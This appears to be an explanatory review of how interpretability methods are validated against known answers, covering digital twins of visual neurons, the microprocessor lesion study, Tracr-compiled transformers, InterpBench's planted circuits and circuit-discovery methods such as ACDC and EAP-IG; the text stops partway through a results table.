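# Real Neurons and Artificial Networks with Known Mechanisms as Tests of Interpretability Methods

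## What a known answer is and why interpretability needs one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network computes and how. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number, its activation. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The people who build the network can therefore read every number in it and still be unable to explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

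An interpretability method produces a claim about what a network, or part of it, computes and how. The claim may be a picture, a diagram or a sentence in English. For most networks nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can check the claim against it, and how convincing the claim seems is a poor substitute. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

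A better test scores the method's output against a ground truth, an answer known independently of the method. Researchers can get a ground truth by building or training a planted network, an artificial network whose mechanism, or a fault in it, they know in advance. They can also get one from living neurons. They use a model of the brain to design images, show them to an animal, and record whether its cells respond as the model predicted.

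### The methods under test

Many interpretability methods have a relative in neuroscience. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways in which brain research might make AI safer, pair the search for an image that excites an artificial unit with the older search for a neuron's preferred stimulus, and the removal of units with causal manipulations of living cells. Five kinds of method matter most here:

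- Feature visualization synthesizes an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. For a unit that detects curves, the result is a picture full of arcs bending the same way.
- A saliency map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a decision. If a network labels a photograph "husky" and the map highlights the snow, the network may have relied on the background.
- Circuit discovery looks for the circuit behind a task, meaning the subset of components and connections that carries it out. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a bag to", a language model should continue with "Mary", and the circuit is whatever small part of the model gets it to do so. The usual tool is the intervention: replace, remove or set the activity of chosen components and see what changes.
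- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. One feature in Anthropic's language model Claude corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, as Mineault and colleagues recount, the model kept steering conversations back to the bridge.
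- Written descriptions state in words what a unit responds to, and a language model usually writes them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the idea to visual neurons in macaque monkeys: a model captions a large set of photographs, and the method condenses the captions of the most exciting and most suppressing ones into a hypothesis about each cell.

### Response, representation and mechanism

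"What does this unit do?" can mean three things, and a ground truth may answer one without answering the others. The response is how the unit reacts to a given input, such as how strongly it fires at a particular photograph. The representation is the set of features that its activity encodes. The mechanism is which parts compute the output, and how.

The curve detectors are an example of all three. Researchers studying an image classifier synthesized preferred images for its units and collected the natural image patches that excited them most. Some units seemed to respond to curves, and tests with drawn curves of varying angle and bend confirmed this. The researchers also learned about representation, because the units formed a family tuned to similar curvature at different orientations. For the mechanism, they worked out a circuit, wrote a program to generate its weights, and found that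 this hand-made version reproduced the main findings from the trained one.

Usually the evidence stops earlier and is easy to overinterpret. Lindsay gives an example in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* Neuroscientists have long discussed "grandmother neurons", cells that might fire only at the sight of one particular person. In an artificial network trained on images, Lindsay's team found similar units that fired only when certain objects were present. The team then traced the flow of information and found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. A method used to measure their selectivity would have described their responses correctly, but anyone who took that selectivity as the explanation of how the network recognizes objects would have been wrong.

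Similarly, knowing what a network represents does not establish its mechanism. A probing classifier is a small model trained to read a property, such as sentence length, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the layer contains that information, but this does not show whether any later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers still need to consider what they may conclude from the presence of information alone.

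Closed-loop tests and planted networks differ in how much ground truth they provide. In a closed-loop test, researchers record neurons, fit a model to them, synthesize images from the model and show those images to the same neurons. This establishes only how these cells fired at these images, as precisely as the variation between repeats allows. It doesn't show which cells and synapses produced the firing, or what the animal's brain does with it. In a planted network, the responses, the mechanism that produces them and the way the rest of the network uses them can all be known. The clearest case is a compiled network, whose weights a program computes directly from written code. But a network trained on a task with a well-known solution may have learned a different one, in which case its builder can only guess at the mechanism.

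### The digital twin between a method and a neuron

Most of these methods cannot run on a brain. Feature visualization, for example, requires computing how a unit's activity would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, which nobody can do for a living cell. Researchers therefore run the method on a digital twin, an artificial network trained to predict how recorded neurons respond to any stimulus. In the typical design that Mineault and colleagues describe, a core network shared by all the neurons turns an image into a list of useful quantities, and each neuron has its own readout, a set of weights on that list. The predicted response of neuron $n$ to image $x$ is roughly $\hat r_n(x) = w_n \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the core and $w_n$ is the neuron's readout. Training adjusts the core and the readouts together on pairs of images and recorded responses, for instance thousands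 of images and thousands of cells from the primary visual cortex of several mice. Some twins also take in the animal's eye position and pupil width.

When a method is applied to a neuron's twin, the resulting claim may be false of the twin, which is an artificial network, or the twin may not match the neuron. For example, if a synthesized image fails to excite the real neuron, the synthesis may have missed the image that the twin responds to most, or it may have found that image but the twin predicted the neuron's response incorrectly.

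A successful result also needs careful interpretation. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out that a synthesized stimulus that makes a biological neuron fire might still contain material that drives the artificial units but that the neuron does not need.

A twin can predict well without working like the cortex inside. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of twins of mouse visual cortex, describes them as "response oracles" whose hidden units can all be measured but which are not circuit-level models of the tissue. Across the architectures in that study, prediction accuracy was informative about a twin's internal representations but did not fully characterize them. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) raise the general worry in the subtitle of *System Identification of Neural Systems*, "If We Got It Right, Would We Know?" So a method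 might describe a twin's mechanism perfectly and still be wrong about the brain.

Some studies take only the first step, checking a method's results against the twin. *Letting the neural code speak* tests its written descriptions by generating new images from them and seeing whether the twin responds as predicted. This is a real test, since a wrong description should produce images that barely activate the twin's unit, but no monkey saw the images. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that responsible use requires the remaining step of testing outside the model, because mechanisms found in a model should generate hypotheses for those experiments, not replace them.

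There are still good reasons to apply interpretability methods to digital twins. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* points out that a model can predict a brain region's activity, and so show that the region responds to language, without revealing whether it responds to food, places or numbers. Mineault and colleagues think the transfer of methods from AI interpretability to neuroscience is underexplored. They recommend finding a minimal set of tools that have proved useful on artificial networks and bringing them back to neuroscience, "particularly when applied to digital twins". They suggest that a twin of the whole primate visual system could be used to investigate how that system builds representations that hold up under adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. They want to use the tools to make discoveries about the brain, some of which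 might help AI safety, rather than to test the tools themselves against neurons.

### A microprocessor as the test animal

The best-known precursor of these tests used a microprocessor rather than neurons or a neural network. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. An earlier project had reconstructed the wiring of 3,510 transistors from photographs of the silicon, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original software. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as "behaviors". They could record every transistor at every moment and interfere with any of them.

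Jonas and Kording also knew what a correct answer looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals switch on particular parts, such as the unit that adds two numbers, and the result goes back to memory or into a small store called a register. The adder is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this account, and Jonas and Kording could compare each analysis with it.

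In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The change made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped every game for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. They call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of these are Donkey Kong transistors, because transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and a game depends on a particular transistor only because of the instructions the game happens to execute.

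Tuning curves were misleading in a different way. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a visual neuron responds most strongly to a certain contrast. But the five such transistors that Jonas and Kording show play no direct part in setting that brightness.

Other analyses found some real structure. An algorithm that sorts components by their wiring identified transistors that hold state in time with the clock and others that mostly act as inverters, though the chip physically has only one type of transistor. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts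 of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. Some components followed the chip's two-phase clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The activity does encode these signals, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. Average activity by region also showed rhythms resembling those in brain recordings, but on the chip these rhythms are by-products.

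The analyses described responses reasonably well and found some real representations, but none of them identified the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

How much this proves about neuroscience is debatable. Brains are noisy and massively parallel, and evolution did not lay them out as engineers lay out a chip. Jonas and Kording say they tested a "naïve use" of the methods. They simulated only the opening seconds of each game, and they think the lesions would have meant more if they had also controlled which code the chip was running. But the chip is smaller and simpler than a brain, it has no noise, and they had complete data, so most of the differences should have made the job easier. They recommend validating methods on complex man-made systems with known ground truth before trusting them on brains. They call the microprocessor a sieve: "good ideas for understanding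 the brain should also help us understand the processor". *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* later discussed the experiment and also described knowing the answer beforehand as crucial.

### Artificial networks as the test animal

Lindsay proposed artificial networks as a closer stand-in for the brain. They share basic properties with neural tissue that a microprocessor lacks, such as units that sum weighted inputs, and researchers can measure and manipulate them just as easily. In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau argued that neuroscience badly needs to test what its analysis methods can do, and that artificial networks can provide that test.

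The 2022 paper proposes applying a tool to a network and grading how useful the result is. The lowest grade is for a result that is null or uninterpretable, followed by one that offers some intuition but suggests no experiment, one that suggests an experiment, and one whose experiment comes out as predicted. For example, a researcher could apply demixed principal component analysis to a network that classifies handwritten digits under different kinds of visual noise. The technique tries to split the network's activity into components that each track a single variable, here the digit or the noise. If the split is clean, the researcher can delete the noise components and see whether classification improves, as it should if the interpretation is right. Lindsay wants researchers to fix the list of tools and networks in advance and publish every outcome, so that failed analyses are reported too.

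Lindsay differs from Jonas and Kording on one point by focusing on ordinary trained networks, whose algorithms nobody knows, and treating that ignorance as an advantage. Someone who already knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it without noticing and then credit the method with finding it. Systems simple enough to have a known answer may also favor methods that find only the tidy mechanisms people already expect.

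Hiding the answer from whoever runs the analysis prevents them from steering it toward that answer, but critics can still fairly object that planted networks are too tidy. Confirmation by experiment has a different weakness, because a mistaken explanation can still make correct predictions. In the microprocessor study, someone who believed in a "Donkey Kong transistor" could predict that disabling it again would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running, and they would be right every time. An experiment with other software on the chip might expose the mistake, but only if somebody thought of it. Jonas and Kording could reject the idea immediately because they had the circuit diagram.

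## Building networks whose mechanism is known

A network compiled from a program has a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler of the same name that turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The compiled networks look so unlike trained ones that later researchers began training networks to follow the same programs. Training produces more natural weights, but makes it less certain that the network's mechanism matches the program.

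### From a program to weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers at each token's position. Each layer reads from this list, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Layers of attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position separately.

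*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose operations are designed to match a transformer's layers. An elementwise operation changes each value in a sequence independently, for example by tripling it. A select operation compares positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as "no later than this one". An aggregate operation averages a variable over the marked positions. A programmer can use a RASP program to work out the minimum number of layers a transformer would need to run it. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several of their tasks, the programs helped predict how many layers and heads the networks needed.

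Tracr first builds a graph of the program's variables and lists the values each one can take, which it can do because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then translates each operation separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which often works as a lookup table. A select and its aggregate become an attention head. The select determines the weights that control which positions the head attends to, and the aggregate determines the weights that control what it copies. Tracr places these blocks in layers so that every value is computed before another block needs it. It also gives each variable its own subspace, a set of dimensions in the residual stream that no other variable uses anywhere in the network. Finally, it fills in the weight matrices.

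The program `frac_prevs` computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, meaning the tokens, their positions and a constant. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input x a c x, the four layers do the following:

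| Component | Job | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | | | | |
| MLP 1 | writes `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | writes `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | | | | |

Attention 2 does the arithmetic by averaging. At position $i$ it spreads its attention evenly over the first $i$ tokens, so it writes

$$\text{frac\_prevs}_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} \text{is\_x}_j .$$

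At the "c", for example, it averages 1, 0 and 0 and gets 1/3. Real attention heads convert scores into positive weights that add up to one, so they cannot ignore any token completely. Tracr therefore multiplies the scores by a large number, 100 by default, which leaves nearly equal weights on the selected tokens and almost nothing on the rest. Attention 1 and MLP 2 do nothing and exist only because the architecture requires attention and MLP layers in pairs. A correct circuit-finding method should therefore return only MLP 1 feeding Attention 2.

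### Why compiled weights are too tidy

Tracr's weights differ from those that ordinary training produces. Most of them are exactly zero. Each variable has its own dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses it, whereas trained networks seem to use superposition, in which features overlap so that the network can represent more of them than it has dimensions. Tracr's variables also line up with single dimensions, so anyone can read the computation directly from the activations. The compiler leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step found in most transformers. RASP's selections are all-or-nothing, so a program cannot assign graded probabilities to possible next words, which is most of what a language model does.

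A circuit finder could do well on many Tracr networks by simply listing every component with nonzero weights, but it would be useless on a trained network, where nearly every component has them. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar" for this reason. They also point out that a good method might fail on compiled models because it depends on some property of real networks that compiled ones lack.

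They themselves tried to make more realistic networks by compressing the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that maps the stream to fewer dimensions when a layer writes to it and expands it when a layer reads from it. The training penalized wrong outputs and any departure from the original network's activations at each layer.

The compressed `frac_prevs` network performed about as well with 6 dimensions as the original did with 14. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for "x") mostly kept their own dimensions. The network dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and represented the position markers in overlapping directions, much as theories of superposition predict.

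Compression worked less well on a sorting program. The compiled version works out each token's target position and records it by switching on the dimension for that position. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. It had apparently begun to record the target position as a single number. So it was doing the task by a different method, even though the training had explicitly penalized this, and Lindner and colleagues could no longer use the program as an exact ground truth. They call this a setback, and it is a serious one, because the network was compiled to provide that ground truth. Compression also leaves the idle components idle, so the crude circuit finder described above would still work.

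### Training a network to follow a program

Another approach is to train a network from scratch and penalize it whenever its internal workings depart from a known program. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed this technique, called interchange intervention training, mainly to help networks generalize (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, 2021). It requires a high-level causal model (a small program whose variables and their effects are known) and an alignment that assigns each variable to some part of the network.

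Training then works with pairs of inputs, a base and a source. Both the program and the network process the source, and the training procedure saves the value of one variable and the activations of the matching part. Both then process the base, but with the saved value swapped in. The program's output after the swap becomes the target for the network's output after the same swap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^H,b,s,V),\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,\Pi(V))\Big)$$

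Here $\mathcal{M}^H$ is the high-level model and $\mathcal{M}^L$ is the network. $\text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M},b,s,V)$ is the output of $\mathcal{M}$ on base input $b$ when variable $V$ is set to the value it takes on source input $s$, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network aligned with $V$.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "A and B", with true as 1 and false as 0. The program has one variable for A and another for B, and the network has two hidden units to match, $h_1 = 0.45A + 0.05B$ and $h_2 = 0.05A + 0.5B$. The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. But suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap in the source's value for A. The program now has two true variables and outputs "true". In the network, the swap changes $h_1$ to 0.45 and leaves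 $h_2$ at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false". The outputs differ because each hidden unit also depends slightly on the other's input, which can't be seen from the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

There are 32 such swaps, and the network matches the program on 26 of them, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. After one training update, it matches on all 32, and its outputs for the four ordinary inputs stay the same. If the loss reaches zero, the program is guaranteed to correctly describe the aligned parts at this level of detail.

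The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the network that aren't aligned with any part of the program. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes $3x+2$ and a network with three nodes, only one of which is supposed to do the computation. Ordinary interchange training never intervenes on the other two, so they could carry $x$ and $-x$, which cancel out. The network would then pass every test on the aligned node, but disturbing either of the other nodes would change the answer.

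This is a serious problem for a benchmark, because the answer key would list those two nodes as outside the circuit, and a method that correctly detected their influence would lose points.

### The strict version

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss, and call the result strict interchange intervention training. The extra term picks a component outside the circuit, swaps in its activation from the source input, and penalizes the network if its output is no longer the correct answer $y_b$ for the base:

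$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}^L,b,s,V^L)\big),\qquad V^L \text{ outside the circuit}$$

A behavior term, $\text{Loss}(y_b, \mathcal{M}^L(b))$, compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one. For the main models, the interchange and behavior terms each have a weight of 1, and the strictness term has one between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training continues until the network passes every swap in a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit.

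Gupta and colleagues compare ordinary and strict interchange training by swapping activations one component at a time and counting how often the output changes. With ordinary training, several components outside the circuit affect the output. With strict training, swapping any one outside component changes the output at most 9% of the time across the 16 main tasks, and nearly all outside components have no effect. Most components inside the circuit change the output every time they are swapped.

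However, setting a component outside the circuit to zero, instead of swapping in its activation from another input, often changes the output. In a network that tracks the balance of open and close tokens, this happens about 75% of the time for the median outside component. One likely reason is that the strictness term lets an outside component contribute a constant, which swapping preserves but zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

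Gupta and colleagues also measured faithfulness in a standard way, by replacing all activations outside the circuit at once with their averages. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63% to 100%. For `frac_prevs`, whose answers lie between 0 and 1, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and about 84% stayed within 0.25. As they point out, replacing so many activations together can put any network into a state that never occurred in training. But given these results, a method that searches for the most faithful circuit may well include components that the answer key leaves out.

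In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) suspected another problem. If training disturbs only one outside component at a time, two of them could act as backups for each other, with later layers ignoring whichever one is disturbed. They therefore disturb each outside component with a probability of 50%, so that training regularly disturbs several at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this method for the models they added later, but not for the 16 they evaluated.

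### What InterpBench contains and how realistic it is

InterpBench has 86 small transformers, 85 of which follow programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, an existing collection. The 16 main tasks include `frac_prevs`, removing consecutive duplicates, flagging spam by keyword, and sorting tokens into positive, negative and neutral by their emojis. Tracr usually needs one or two attention heads per layer, but the networks have up to four, so that there are spare heads for an interpretability method to reject.

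The remaining model performs indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task. Gupta and colleagues took a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2 small, simplified it to three steps, and trained a new network to follow it. The first step finds the name that occurs twice, the second passes it on as a name to avoid, and the third raises the probability of all other names. The network has 6 layers with 4 heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions.

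The main evidence that these networks are realistic comes from comparing their weights with those of a normally trained network. For `frac_prevs`, Gupta and colleagues trained another transformer with no constraint on its mechanism, then compared histograms of the weights in the first MLP's output matrix. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from the normally trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network, 0.16 after strict training, and 0.12 after ordinary interchange training.

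That is a big improvement, but the figures cover only one task, and a histogram doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the weights in the matrix would destroy the computation without changing the histogram.

A second comparison is closer to how researchers use these networks. Gupta and colleagues ran a circuit-finding algorithm at different levels of strictness, removed the parts it rejected, and recorded the accuracy of what remained. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the results for normally trained networks was 0.80 for strictly trained networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. It was 0.86 for networks given ordinary interchange training, so closing the loophole may have made the networks slightly less realistic, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim.

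In both comparisons, "natural" means a tiny transformer trained on the same toy task. The indirect object task allows a rough comparison with a real language model. In GPT-2 small, swapping the activation of a component in the accepted circuit changes the output 2.8% of the time on average, and swapping one outside it does so 0.9% of the time. (These averages leave out the first MLP, which has a very large effect and an unclear status.) In InterpBench's model, components in the circuit change the output between 48% and 100% of the time, and those outside it almost never do. Some of the gap arises because each step in the InterpBench model has its own layer. Still, the real circuit seems spread out and highly redundant, while the planted one has a clear boundary that should make it much easier to find.

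Networks made by strict training also have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they scored perfectly. Gupta and colleagues think the small gradients may explain why some gradient-based circuit finders did poorly on these networks.

### The attempt to enlarge it

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed more planted networks for *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, because they wanted to train a model on many known circuits and have it predict new ones. They started with 30 candidate programs from TracrBench, one of which did not compile within the time limit. They trained a network on each of the other 29 with InterpBench's strict procedure, then reloaded each network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behavior on new inputs. 21 networks failed the check, which left 8.

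These networks failed because they could not do the task reliably, not because they used the wrong mechanism. Some might have worked with more tuning, since Gupta and colleagues found that results depended on the weight of the strictness term and on the random seed, by amounts that varied a lot between tasks. The candidates may also have been unusually hard, since InterpBench had already used 59 TracrBench programs. But a yield of 8 out of 30 suggests that the bottleneck is training, because language models can write as many programs as anyone wants. If only some of those programs can be turned into working networks, the benchmark will also be biased towards algorithms that are easy for a small transformer to learn under these constraints.

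The existing collection is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded one of InterpBench's released models as defective and another 48 as duplicates, which had the same circuits as 8 models they kept. Tracr's design helps explain the duplicates. Many of the tasks apply one function to each number separately, such as cubing it, taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime. Tracr turns any such function into a single MLP that works as a lookup table, so the tables differ but the circuit is the same. Tan and colleagues had 41 usable networks, which they sorted into 23 groups of related programs. The largest network had 128 components and 1,520 connections by their count.

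Adding programs does not necessarily add new circuits, so a method's average score over 86 models may largely reflect its success on a few simple circuits. A bigger benchmark would need programs with different structures, which are likely to be longer and harder to train networks to implement.

### Small and unnatural

Even a much larger collection would be open to the objection that its networks are nothing like the ones people want to understand. Each network carries out one algorithm, whereas a language model uses shared components for an enormous number of subtasks. The networks also have so few features that Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them, and researchers who test sparse autoencoders often use synthetic activations instead.

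The people who build these networks accept most of this. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that cannot find the right circuit in its networks will not find it in a state-of-the-art language model. This is a reasonable defense of using the benchmark to rule out methods, but it does not show that the methods that pass will work on state-of-the-art models.

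## Circuit-finding methods tested on known circuits

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of interventions. In automatic circuit discovery, an algorithm does this search. Researchers can check whether it finds the right circuit by testing it on networks with planted circuits, such as those in InterpBench.

### Searching by patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the best-known circuit-finding algorithm. ACDC treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each node can affect every later one through the residual stream, and each of these possible connections is an edge. The paper's graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

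The user supplies prompts that bring out the task and corrupted prompts that do not. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. If the first year is 1501 instead, almost any ending is acceptable. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Take one edge into the output and patch it, which means replacing what it carries on the normal prompt with the saved value from the corrupted prompt.
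3. Measure how far the predictions are now from the full network's. If patching the edge increased this distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. After testing every edge into a node, move to the next node back, and continue until the input.

If $G$ is the full network and $H$ is what remains of it, ACDC deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{w\to v\})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau .$$

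On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

Deleted edges carry corrupted values for the rest of the search, so the order of testing can matter. If two edges carry the same information and the network needs only one of them, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues noticed that order had an effect in one of their experiments.

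### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching requires a separate run of the network for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It runs the network on the normal and the corrupted prompt, then computes the gradient, meaning how steeply the score for the task changes with each activation. The estimated effect of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

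$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u\to v}=(a_u-a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the score.

EAP assumes that the slope of the score stays constant between the two activations. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

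EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. In the example, the slope is 1 over half the range and 0 over the other half, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two prompts at the network's input and computes the later activations from that blend. Another, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations at each layer separately, which takes longer.

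Other methods, such as subnetwork probing, learn a mask. They give each component or edge an adjustable weight and train the weights to preserve the network's output while switching off as many components or edges as possible.

### What faithfulness misses

Without a known circuit, researchers usually judge the result by its faithfulness. A common definition is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

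where $m(C)$ is the task score when the circuit $C$ runs with everything else patched, $m(N)$ is the full network's score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the full network.

A circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score of 1 and still contain parts that do nothing. In the compiled `frac_prevs` network, for example, adding the idle first attention layer to the correct circuit would leave the score at 1.

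A faithful circuit can also leave out parts that matter. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the rare prompts on which GPT-2 small gets the "Mary and John" task wrong. They tested the accepted hand-found circuit and three automatically found ones, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. On a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, which included 225 errors, restoring selected attention heads at particular word positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The omitted heads had therefore helped produce the errors, but leaving them out barely affected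 an average taken over mostly correct answers.

When the circuit is known, researchers can count the edges a method misses and the edges it wrongly includes. Suppose 10 of a network's 100 edges belong to the circuit, and a method returns 12 edges, 8 of them correct. Its true-positive rate is 8/10, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 4/90, or about 4%. Loosening the threshold for including an edge raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, called the AUROC, summarizes the method's performance. The AUROC equals the chance that the method scores a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

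Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC this way in 2023, mostly against circuits that people had found by hand. Those circuits may be unreliable standards, because if ACDC finds a real edge that people overlooked, it is marked wrong. Two of the tasks avoided this problem by using compiled networks. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched with activations from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it patched with zeros. The networks and search procedure were the same, so the difference came entirely from the replacement activations.

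### InterpBench's comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on InterpBench's 16 main networks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and subnetwork probing applied either to components or to edges. ACDC had significantly higher AUROCs than plain EAP and both kinds of probing. In the comparison with component probing, the p-value was about 0.0004, and a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues' smaller comparison had not clearly shown which of these two methods was better.

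Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, and concluded that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a test on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference. On one network, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work.

Plain EAP's weakness is what we would expect from the flat-slope example, since strictly trained networks have very small gradients. If ordinary training leaves steeper slopes, plain EAP would perform better on an ordinary network than it does on InterpBench.

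### One known circuit beside four language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a known circuit and on ordinary language models. Its four circuit-finding tasks are the "Mary and John" task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. The ordinary models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues also used InterpBench's strict procedure to train a small network with a planted circuit for the "Mary and John" task. They added it because nobody knows how high or low faithfulness could go in an ordinary network.

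For the language models, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their main score is the average distance between $f$ and 1 across those sizes, so 0 is best. For the planted network, they used AUROC. The table gives the results for "Mary and John" on the three models where every method ran.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
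|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, patching with learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learns a mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
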